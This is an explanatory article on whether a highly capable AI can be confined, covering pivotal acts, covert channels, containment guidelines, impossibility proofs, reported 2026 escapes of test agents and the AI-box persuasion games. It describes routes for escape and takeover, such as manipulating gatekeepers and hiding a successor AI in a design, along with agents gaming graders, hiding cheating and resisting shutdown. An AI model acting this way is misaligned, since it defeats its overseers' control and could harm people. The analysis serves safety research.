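# Can a highly capable AI be confined in a box, and could people judge the plans it proposes?

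## What are an AI box and a pivotal act?

An AI box is an isolated computer system that lets an artificial intelligence affect the world only through a few restricted channels. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have argued about the idea for more than thirty years. Its appeal is that people could build a machine far more capable than any person, keep it confined, and use what it works out. One objection is that the machine would get out. Another, which applies even if the machine stays confined, comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Yudkowsky argues that the only answers valuable enough to matter would be plans that nobody could evaluate. His argument depends on the idea of a pivotal act, an action that changes the situation decisively, in this case by stopping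 anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

### The box and the people around it

In the simplest arrangement, a laboratory runs the AI on a computer with no network connection, and a person in the room types questions and reads the replies. LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, calls this person the AI's "human liaison" in its glossary entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*. The wider term "operators" includes everyone who runs the boxed AI, reads its answers or decides what to do with them. An engineer who decides to build a water pump from the AI's drawings is an operator, even if she has never seen the computer.

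An output channel is any route by which information leaves the box, including unintended ones such as radio signals from the computer's own circuits. Text on a screen is a wide channel, while a lamp that lights for "yes" and stays dark for "no" is far narrower because it carries a single bit per question. Yudkowsky has discussed an even stricter design, in which the AI may only submit proofs of theorems that the operators chose beforehand. A simple program checks each proof and then deletes it, so the operators learn only that the theorem has a proof. A narrower channel gives the AI less room to influence whoever reads the output, but it also carries less useful information.

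An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions. If asked for a molecule that blocks a certain virus, it returns a formula and does nothing else. The term describes the AI's purpose, while "box" describes what an AI can reach, so an oracle need not be boxed. A question-answering system with an open internet connection is an oracle without a box, and a chess program on a sealed computer is boxed but isn't an oracle. Still, people often assume that an oracle is in a box, and Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia Yudkowsky wrote for, treats the study of oracles as sometimes synonymous with the study of boxes.

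An oracle restricted to answering questions can still affect the world. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* points out that a sufficiently intelligent agent could have a deep effect through only the questions it receives and the answers it gives. The entry concludes that an oracle with goals of its own is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. If that is right, people who box such an oracle still have to solve the problem the box was meant to avoid, which is giving an AI goals compatible with ours.

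### Why anyone would box an AI

That problem is the difficulty of knowing what an AI is aiming at. Developers train a modern system by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They can't tell just by looking at the finished values what the system would do in a new situation. In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky says that nobody has a general method for putting a particular goal into such a system, or for verifying that the goal is there. Developers can test how a system behaves, but one with bad goals could behave well in order to pass the tests.

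People want answers from a highly capable AI, such as a cure for a cancer, and those answers would be worth having even if nobody could yet inspect the AI's goals. A box seems to make that inspection unnecessary. The reasoning is that an AI that can reach only a screen can do little harm, whatever its goals.

There are two proposals for boxing an AI. In the first, developers confine a new system while they watch it and decide whether to give it more freedom. The box has to hold for a limited time, against systems that may still be fairly modest. In the second, the AI stays inside permanently and people use its answers. The box then has to hold against the most capable system anyone ever puts in it, and the answers have to be useful enough to justify the effort. Yudkowsky aims his argument at the second proposal.

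Work on boxing, as Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes it, includes building computers and simulated environments from which nothing can leak, and foreseeing how an AI might exploit the channels that remain, especially to manipulate the operators. It also includes designing an AI that has no incentive to leave or to manipulate anyone. But a developer who could reliably make an AI want to stay in the box and answer honestly would already have solved a good part of the problem of giving an AI the right goals, and would need the box much less.

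### Pivotal acts and passive safety

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He chose such a long horizon because almost any work can be argued to be "relevant" to the future of AI, and he wanted a term that people could not stretch to fit whatever they were already doing. Curing cancer does not count, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, does not count either, nor does making a billion dollars on the stock market.

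One of Yudkowsky's positive examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at ten thousand times human speed, so that they do more than eight hundred years of work in a calendar month. The act would not save the world by itself, since the researchers might still fail to find a way of making advanced AI safe. But it would replace a rushed effort with an unhurried one, which is why he counts it as pivotal. He compares the development of AI to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a disaster. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is very welcome but not pivotal, because the game goes on much as before.

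The word "pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but since late 2021 Arbital has reserved it for events that help. The argument about boxes concerns only pivotal acts that stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train AI systems. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power such an act would take.

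A system is passively safe if it lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's deliberately silly examples include a sponge and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The most useful item on his list is Google Maps. He puts a nuclear reactor core at the other extreme, since it avoids a meltdown only as long as people actively maintain the properties that prevent one. A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. The AI would have to be as harmless as Google Maps yet able to do something as consequential as burning every GPU, and Yudkowsky thinks that nothing meets both conditions.

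### How the idea developed

The claim that a box cannot work is older than the claim that it would be useless. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) responded to a proposal by Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, and proposed confining them with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". If you were locked in your house, he wrote, with limited data access to masters outside who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

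In this thought experiment, ten years for the prisoner are a little over five minutes for the masters. The prisoner is only a fast human mind, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, and he expected a mind of a better kind to be even harder to confine. The thought experiment is weak evidence, because Vinge did not say what the advice would be, and the masters' slowness matters less if they can take a year of their own time to think it over. Vinge also objected to Drexler's other method, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly inferior to unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the same worry about rivals.

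Seventeen years later, in *The singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system must affect us to be useful or even interesting, and information leaves the simulation as soon as anyone looks at it. He added that the builders should also keep information about humanity from getting in, which earlier discussions had mostly overlooked. A superintelligence with access to human texts could model human psychology and work out what would make its observers release it. Chalmers thought confinement was close to hopeless for a superintelligence but quite reasonable for the systems that come first, and he still recommended building those in virtual worlds, as the quarantine proposal suggests.

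Around 2015, Yudkowsky connected boxing to pivotal acts in his pages on Arbital. He wrote that the central difficulty of boxing is to describe a channel that an AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to be pivotal, meaning that it changes the fate of the world. This was a higher standard than that of Chalmers, who had asked only for output that was of some use, and much of the later disagreement is about whether the higher standard is justified. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post against loose use of the term, dates its wider discussion to 2020 and its rapid uptake to a series of conversations that MIRI released in 2021.

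The best-known statement is *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published on 5 June 2022. It lists many reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work), will kill everyone. The later edition on MIRI's website replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in several places, but this does not affect the argument.

### The argument in five steps

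Yudkowsky did not set the argument out in one place. Its parts lie in separate entries of the list, and put together they run like this:

1. Other developers will soon build dangerous AI unless something stops them. The chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Yudkowsky reckons that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five more will be able to, and that restraint among the leaders only delays this.
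2. No weak pivotal act is available. An AI too feeble to be dangerous is also too feeble to stop all the others.
3. A plan that is good enough must therefore use knowledge that people lack. If present knowledge were sufficient, people could carry out the plan today without the AI.
4. People then cannot check the plan. They would be in the position of someone in the thirteenth century who studies the design of an air conditioner and cannot tell why the air should come out cold.
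5. A box that releases the plan gives no protection, and a box that withholds it gives no benefit.

Yudkowsky's standard of safety is low. He writes that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. His claim is about what people can do in the time available, when they may not survive their first serious mistake.

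Step 1 combines a forecast about rival developers with the assumption that what they build will be dangerous by default. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, rejects the assumption. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI will have catastrophically wrong goals by default, but he finds this plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

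Critics of step 2 tend to reject the focus on pivotal acts rather than propose a weak one. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, an August 2022 post, collects the views of eight team members, who spoke for themselves and not for the company. One member told a reader that most of them thought the world was unlikely to need a single decisive move by a small group. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch wants humanity as a whole to make a large change of course, but objects to achieving it through one act by one person, institution or AI system. A commenter on the *"Pivotal Acts"* post denied that small changes generally fail to add up. If modest improvements can add up to safety, then modest answers from a boxed AI are worth having, including ones that people can check, and a box can be useful even if no plan for a pivotal act comes out of it.

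Drexler's proposal contradicted step 4, since he expected people to examine a confined machine's results and use them safely. Researchers in scalable oversight share that hope, and develop methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided, often with the help of other AIs. The objection to step 5 is milder. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that is summarised in Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*, reviews the dangers at length, including an oracle that exploits its operators' psychological weaknesses. It concludes that oracles are probably safer than AGIs left free. Yudkowsky could accept that comparison and still expect everyone to die. He also allows that boxing can work on "relatively weak AGIs".

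### Escape and the harmful plan

Discussions of boxing often conflate two failures that have different causes and remedies. In an escape, the AI comes to act outside the box, which it might do by exploiting a software flaw or persuading an operator to connect it to a network. With a harmful plan, the AI stays in the box, and the operators read its answer and carry it out themselves. LessWrong's entry on boxing lists the challenges of preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out. Both concern escape, so a laboratory could fully meet both and still build a harmful design from the AI.

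The disaster Yudkowsky usually describes could happen whether an AI escapes its box or people carry out its plan. In his usual version, the AI escapes by gaining access to the internet. It emails DNA sequences to companies that send back the corresponding proteins, then bribes or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory for further machinery. But the operators might instead have asked for such a factory, perhaps to disable dangerous computers elsewhere. They would then order and mix the proteins themselves, knowing that the AI had designed the factory. Yudkowsky includes both cases in his list of systems that leave no room for a second try, putting an AI explicitly authorised to build nanotechnology first and one that breaks out to build it later.

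An AI could propose a harmful plan without hating anyone. Its design might do what the operators asked but also have a side effect that the AI had no reason to avoid or mention. This differs from misuse, where the result the operators wanted is itself harmful. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, regards something close to misuse as the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence. He means the raw power it will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a machine slips out of control. Keeping an obedient oracle in a perfect box would not reduce that risk.

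Better isolation, stricter access rules and operators trained to resist persuasion all make escape harder. They don't protect against a harmful plan, because the plan leaves through the channel that the operators keep open on purpose. To guard against that, the operators have to judge the plan itself or have good reason to trust the AI that wrote it. A harmful plan can also be the means of escape. Vinge's prisoner gets out because his masters follow his advice, and Yudkowsky describes an AI that hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design of a nanosystem. By building the nanosystem, the operators start a second AI outside the box without ever opening it.

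## Can a computer be sealed against the program it runs?

Engineers were trying to confine untrusted programs decades before any AI was capable enough to need confining. They found that information can leave a computer by routes nobody designed, and that closing every route requires more sacrifices than most users will accept. Some theorists argue that confining a superintelligence is mathematically impossible, but their central proof is about predicting what a program will do, and a program can be confined without such a prediction.

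### The confinement problem

Suppose a customer wants to run someone else's program on private data. The program has to read the data to do its job, and the customer fears that it will also pass the data to the program's owner. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. A program that calculates badly gives the customer wrong results to complain about, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

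Lampson distinguished storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels. A storage channel is something the program writes and the program's owner reads later, such as a file. A legitimate channel is one the program needs to do business. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner must get a copy and the program can hide a message in the amount. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can work the machine hard at some moments and lightly at others, and a second program running at the same time can read the slowdowns as ones and zeros. The signal may be faint and noisy, but if the program has any effect on the machine, a suitable code will get the message through, perhaps very slowly.

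Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical". Programs depend on the operating system for memory, files and processor time, and each of those services can carry a signal. He proposed instead that the customer should trust the operating system and dictate everything that the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would calculate the bill in advance, and the operating system would make the program run at a fixed pace. Enforcing this could take a lot of work, so Lampson mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much a covert channel can carry. He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

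Lampson's leaking program has an owner outside who knows the code and is waiting for the message. An AI in a box may have no such partner, and a covert signal has no effect if nobody decodes it. But Lampson's customer only needs to keep data secret, and leaking a few bits of a large file may not matter much. An AI's operators also need to guard against its influence, and a short message could be enough to influence someone. Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels, such as the bill, is for the customer to calculate their contents beforehand. This doesn't work for an AI, because operators who could calculate its answers beforehand wouldn't need it.

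### Why engineers limit leaks instead of abolishing them

Lampson's less demanding option became standard practice for computers that handled military secrets. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives three ways to handle a known covert channel: removing it from the system's design, reducing the rate at which it can carry information, or auditing it by keeping records that can reveal when a program has used it.

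Designers usually remove a channel by stopping programs from sharing resources. If each program has its own fixed portion of memory, no program can signal to another by using memory up, but some portions then sit idle while other programs run short. Applied to processors, the same approach lets programs run at the same time only if they have the same security level, which in the worst case leaves all but one processor idle. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner had already concluded that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with few drawbacks, but that closing covert ones seemed to bring an "unreasonable performance penalty".

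Engineers who want to limit a channel first have to measure it. The guide gives a simple formula for the highest rate a channel can reach, in bits per second:

$$B = \frac{b}{T_r + T_s + 2T_{cs}}$$

Here $T_s$ is the average time the sender needs to set a bit, $T_r$ is the average time the receiver needs to prepare for it and read it, $T_{cs}$ is the time the machine takes to switch between programs, and $b$ is a coding factor that is normally 1. In one worked example, a program signals through the operating system's table of files. $T_s$, $T_r$ and $T_{cs}$ are 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, so a bit takes about 21 milliseconds and the channel carries roughly 47 bits per second. Adding a one-second delay to each bit would cut the rate to just under one bit per second.

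Some remedies have few drawbacks. Many systems numbered new programs in sequence, which created a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random nearly closed it. Making the clocks that programs can see less precise slowed one system by only 5 or 6 percent. Evaluators in that period considered 100 bits per second a high rate, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings.

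That last figure cannot safely be applied to an AI box. At one bit per second, a channel delivers almost four megabytes in a year, which is the text of several long novels. That is slow for a spy who wants an archive of documents, but fast enough for an AI that needs to send out only one letter or small program. Operators can limit the leak by keeping runs short and erasing the machine between them. But the safe rate still depends on what the AI could do with a short message, which nobody has measured for a mind far more capable than ours.

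### What a container for AI would need

AI researchers want a container to provide secrecy, but they also have to trust what they observe inside it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical AI, as capable as one of the smartest people, that has been trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players already exploit bugs in the game to reach scores its designers never intended. The AI would regard those bugs as ordinary features of its world. If a flaw in the game gave access to the underlying computer, and controlling that computer allowed a higher score, the AI would have a reason to take control even if it had no wish for freedom. Its developers would be running the test to find out what the AI could do, so they might learn that the test was dangerous only by running it.

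Babcock and his co-authors list six requirements. The container should close unintended channels in both directions, including radio interference and deleted files still on a disk. It should protect logs so that the AI can't falsify the record of what it computed. It needs reliable checks that shut the AI down when something looks wrong, and the AI must not be able to remove them or study them closely. Developers should be able to repeat a run exactly. They should also be able to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Tests that run at the same time should not be able to communicate with each other.

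Physically disconnecting the computer from networks, known as an air gap, meets only part of the first requirement. It does not protect the logs or the state of the hardware, and people undermine it when they plug something in to work around a technical problem. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed developers could build a container that did, mostly from existing tools. They wanted several different kinds of layers, so that a flaw in one would expose only the next, and alarms to stop the AI before it got through them all.

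They were less confident about the layers themselves. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for the main products that isolate one program from another. Every major product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws easy enough for humans to find, but saw no reason to think any of these products would ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. The graphics processors that AI systems run on make isolation harder, because their control software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine.

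The *Guidelines* grade containment by what it costs the people who use it:

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About the same as adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Live outside supervision, specialised hardware, stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
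| Heavy | A severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, computing on encrypted data throughout, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Only heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence, and Babcock and colleagues expected that developers who used it would fall behind in a race with others. Vinge saw the same pressure working against rules built into a machine's mind. It also affects researchers inside a laboratory, who may disable something important to get their work done if a container is too awkward to use. The *Guidelines* therefore treat ease of use as necessary for security.

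All three researchers agreed with Vinge that containment is not a long-term answer. They wanted to use it for testing while people developed AI systems that would not need a container. Their view supports the temporary quarantine proposed in the previous section, but gives little support to the other proposal there, the permanent box that Yudkowsky attacks.

### The proof that containment is incomputable

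*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes a much bolder claim, that no amount of engineering could be enough. It bases this claim on the halting problem, which is to decide from the text of a program and its input whether the program will ever finish. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can do this.

Suppose a program called Halt could always determine correctly whether a given program would finish on a given input. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt returns yes, and stops if Halt returns no. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if Halt predicts that it will finish, and finishes if Halt predicts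 that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so a program that is always correct about this cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to safety as follows:

1. Suppose a program Harm(*R*, *D*) always finishes and always correctly reports whether program *R*, run on input *D*, harms people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if that ever finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
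3. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody, because *T* is an abstract machine with no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* finishes.
4. Now ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer is yes if *T* finishes on *I*, and no if it does not.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Since nothing can do that, Harm does not exist.

In symbols, the fourth step is

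$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". They assume that such a machine can simulate any other program, that its input includes anything a program could receive, and that the language of its program contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

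### What the proof leaves possible

The theorem correctly rules out a perfect judge of every program, but the same reasoning applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves point out that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary phone app will start a nuclear war. Yet people use their phones every day and have good reason to feel safe. So the proof alone can't show that a superintelligence is uncontainable in any sense that an ordinary app is not.

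One weakness is in the step from all programs to a particular one. An interpreter, a program that runs any other program it receives, could be written to skip every instruction that would affect the outside world. It could still simulate any computation, as the assumption requires, and its language would still include the harmful operation. But it would never perform that operation, and anyone who read its code could see this. The ability to simulate any computation is therefore not enough to make a program's harmfulness undecidable. The program must also be able to act on what it computes, and a box is supposed to remove that ability.

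The theorem also does not rule out a cautious checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within an hour. Suppose *T* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century and do not know whether one exists, so nobody knows whether the matching HaltHarm would ever hurt anyone. The checker would find no proof of safety, so it would refuse the program. It would also refuse some harmless programs, which is why it does not contradict the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such checkers only through their definition, which requires a control strategy to allow everything that is not predicted to do harm; without that requirement, leaving a superintelligence switched off would count as containing it.

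The main problem with cautious checkers is how many programs they would reject. Software engineers prove that some programs behave correctly, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that these methods work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They say the methods would be useless for a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty, because it would need powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical objection, and it may well hold for any attempt to prove that the AI itself is harmless. But it does not follow from the theorem, and it is weaker against a boxed oracle, whose input can be a question and a library instead of live data about the world.

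Time limits also make a difference. If every program must stop after a fixed number of steps, a checker can run *T* in isolation for that many steps and see whether it finishes. No paradox arises, but the checker needs about as much computing power as the program it is checking. This is less of a problem for an oracle, because running it in a sealed machine and reading its answer is itself the isolated trial. No simulation of the machine can show what people will do once they have read the answer.

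Alfonseca and colleagues also use the busy beaver problem to suggest how hard prediction is in practice. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of its size that stop. The best program they knew of with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about forty other candidates had yet to be fully analyzed. With six states, the record holder ran for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps. If programs this small are so hard to analyze, they argue, a superintelligence will be harder still. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the old record holder was the champion. The general problem remains undecidable, but people solved this part of it by working long enough on a limited set of programs.

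The proof is least relevant to confinement. In the paper, control means predicting whether a program will do harm and then deciding whether to run it. An AI box is meant to work without that prediction by leaving the program no means of acting, just as a bank vault protects money without anyone predicting what a burglar will try. The third step of the proof even depends on this idea, since *T* is harmless there only because it has no contact with the world. A box can fail for all the reasons that Lampson and Babcock gave, but those reasons concern particular machines and the people who run them.

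Part of the argument still holds. A capable AI that wanted to deceive a checker could write code whose effects depend on questions the checker cannot answer, whereas an ordinary app's developer has no reason to make it hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues say only that it is not obvious whether the practical safety of everyday software extends to a superintelligence, and that no AI can guarantee zero risk of catastrophe from another. Both claims are much weaker than the paper's title and hard to dispute.

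### Broader claims of impossibility

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* adds four more obstacles. She defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario, and she argues that nobody can have such control over AGI or superintelligence.

She begins with incompleteness, by which she means that some orders are self-defeating. An AI that receives the order "Disobey this order" cannot obey it without disobeying it. This is true, and it recalls Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. But operators can avoid giving such orders, and the possibility of writing them does not make confinement any weaker.

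In her section on indeterminacy, she argues that no set of rules can capture morality. A self-driving car may have to choose between its passengers and a group of pedestrians, and different moral theories give different answers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write good values into an AI, or to write a rule that sorts good answers from bad ones, but a machine can enforce a rule such as "no network traffic" without making any moral judgment.

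Haider uses "incorrigibility" to mean that an AI may resist correction. She cites a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI ignored a shutdown command because its rewards gave it no good reason to obey, and work by Nate Soares and colleagues on the difficulty of designing an AI that accepts being switched off. Both concern what an AI would want, whereas a box is meant to be safe whatever the AI wants, with a power switch that the AI's program cannot reach. They are still a reason for operators to expect an AI to look for weaknesses in the box.

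Unverifiability rests on a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Suppose a formal system can prove, for some statement *P*, that if *P* is provable in the system then *P* is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove *P*. So a system that could prove this about every statement would be able to prove every statement, including false ones. Haider imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that takes only actions it can prove to be good and wants to build a more powerful successor. To approve the successor, it would have to trust reasoning at least as strong as its own, and Löb's theorem rules out the obvious way to do that.

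This is an obstacle to an AI that certifies its own improvements. The wall of a box, by contrast, can be a small, fixed piece of software or hardware that does not grow with the AI, and people can use ordinary mathematics to check that it does what its designers specified. The check covers only the design as the engineers described it. If they leave out the processor's heat or the flicker of a power supply, the proof does not rule out leaks through those channels, and Lampson's doubt that anyone could list every channel still applies.

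Haider recommends that researchers give up on perfect control, accept "a small but non-zero error rate", and focus on detecting and limiting bad behaviour. Few people on either side of the debate about boxes ask for perfection. Yudkowsky would settle for odds far worse than any engineer would accept for a bridge. But a small error rate can add up to a large risk over many runs. If each run has an independent one in ten thousand chance of an escape, ten thousand runs have about a 63 percent chance of at least one. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on whether people can recover from an escape, and Yudkowsky's argument is about systems from which they could not.

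### Escapes from tests in 2026

Until recently, almost everything written about AI containment was theoretical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and reached 41 of its production server workers in an attack involving about 700 agents, according to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*. Anthropic identified three incidents in which its Claude models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. The same article, by a manager at the security company Forescout, mentions separate cases disclosed by OpenAI in which models went beyond their intended limits in test environments run by third parties.

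Several details of the Hugging Face case match what Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had feared ten years earlier. They expected an AI that knew it was being tested to try to pass, and thought this alone could give it a reason to interfere with its surroundings. Harsh Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* recounts that the agents were looking for ways around the automatic scoring of a test that many of them believed to be impossible, and had not set out to attack Hugging Face. According to Mint, 198 of the 898 tasks were practically impossible, meaning no model had ever solved them. The case closely resembles the Super Mario example, since in both the escape is a way to get a better score.

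OpenAI's arrangements also fell short on at least two of the six requirements. Tests should not be able to communicate with each other, yet about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently were in contact. Alarms should stop an AI before it gets far, yet OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The logs seem to have been better protected. Mint reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders but did not manage to alter the final logs that human reviewers saw. This helps explain how investigators could later reconstruct so much of what happened.

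These events are strong evidence about containment as leading laboratories practised it. The laboratories knew they were testing systems for skill at breaking into computers and had every reason to keep them contained, but they failed more than once. These systems were not the vastly superhuman minds discussed in the boxing debate. If containment built under commercial pressure fails against today's agents, we should not expect containment of the same quality to hold something much more capable.

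These incidents are weaker evidence about what a purpose-built box could do. TechRadar distinguishes cases in which models broke through isolation from cases in which configuration errors had left a route to the internet open and the models had been told that they were in a simulation. In the latter cases, there was no sealed box for the AI to escape. The OpenAI test ran with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A hacking test also has to give the AI tools, software and targets, each of which may have flaws. An oracle that receives a question and returns a page of text needs far fewer such components. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many tests ended without an escape, so the incidents do not give a failure rate.

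Defenders of boxing can fairly say that in 2026 nobody had tried heavy containment and seen it fail. But configuration mistakes are a normal part of running computers, and the people who would build the special box are the people who made these mistakes. A more capable AI could be harder to contain simply because it would notice a larger share of the mistakes already there. A simpler box would contain fewer, and its builders could test it before relying on it. Babcock and colleagues suggested giving a security expert the same access the AI would have and seeing whether the expert could get out. A box that withstood years of such attempts would deserve some trust against attackers of roughly human ability, which is about the most the *Guidelines* expected of any existing product.

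## Could the AI persuade its operators to release it?

An AI in a box could try to influence the people who run it, as well as attack the hardware and software that a security expert would normally test. Operators read what the AI writes, and they can connect the machine to a network or copy its files elsewhere, so the AI could get out by persuading them, however well engineers seal the computer. Removing the operators would prevent this, but then nobody would read the AI's answers. Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker warns that "Humans are not secure" and the other replies that he can always just say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky started to test that reply by playing the AI himself.

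### The AI-box experiments

The AI-box experiment is a game in which two people type to each other in a private chat. One plays a boxed AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI against one gatekeeper in March 2002 and another in July. The players agreed in advance only on secrecy and playing for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper kept the AI in the box, but both gatekeepers let it out.

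In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) described people who planned to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly, and who could not imagine being convinced against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong, and his policy was to play only against people who held that view.

After the second game, he wrote down the rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. Some rules help the AI player, who decides the results of any test in the scenario. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper has sole authority over release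 and may not consult anyone else.

Neither player may reveal what the other wrote without consent. In another message under the same heading, dated 9 July 2002, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say the argument would not have worked on them, and that they would find it harder to believe they were immune if they did not know what had happened.

People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. He played three more games, won the first and lost the other two. He then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In total, he won three of his five games as the AI.

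Others have had mixed results. According to LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached, and won many but not all of them. A forum member who writes as Tuxedage lost a game as the AI in January 2013. Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI that September in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, then two more losses in a third post later that month. Players have continued to post results since then, including a gatekeeper's win in 2022 and a loss described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default and regards the exceptions as statistical anomalies.

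### How much the games prove

A single genuine release is enough to show that text can persuade someone who had resolved to refuse. The games are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. If Yudkowsky's five games were independent trials with the same chance of success, his three wins would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

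The conditions also changed between games. In the later ones, the gatekeepers stood to lose serious money, and Yudkowsky thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. Both of his losses came in those games. Perhaps people resist better when they have something to lose, but two losses are too few to distinguish that from ordinary differences between opponents.

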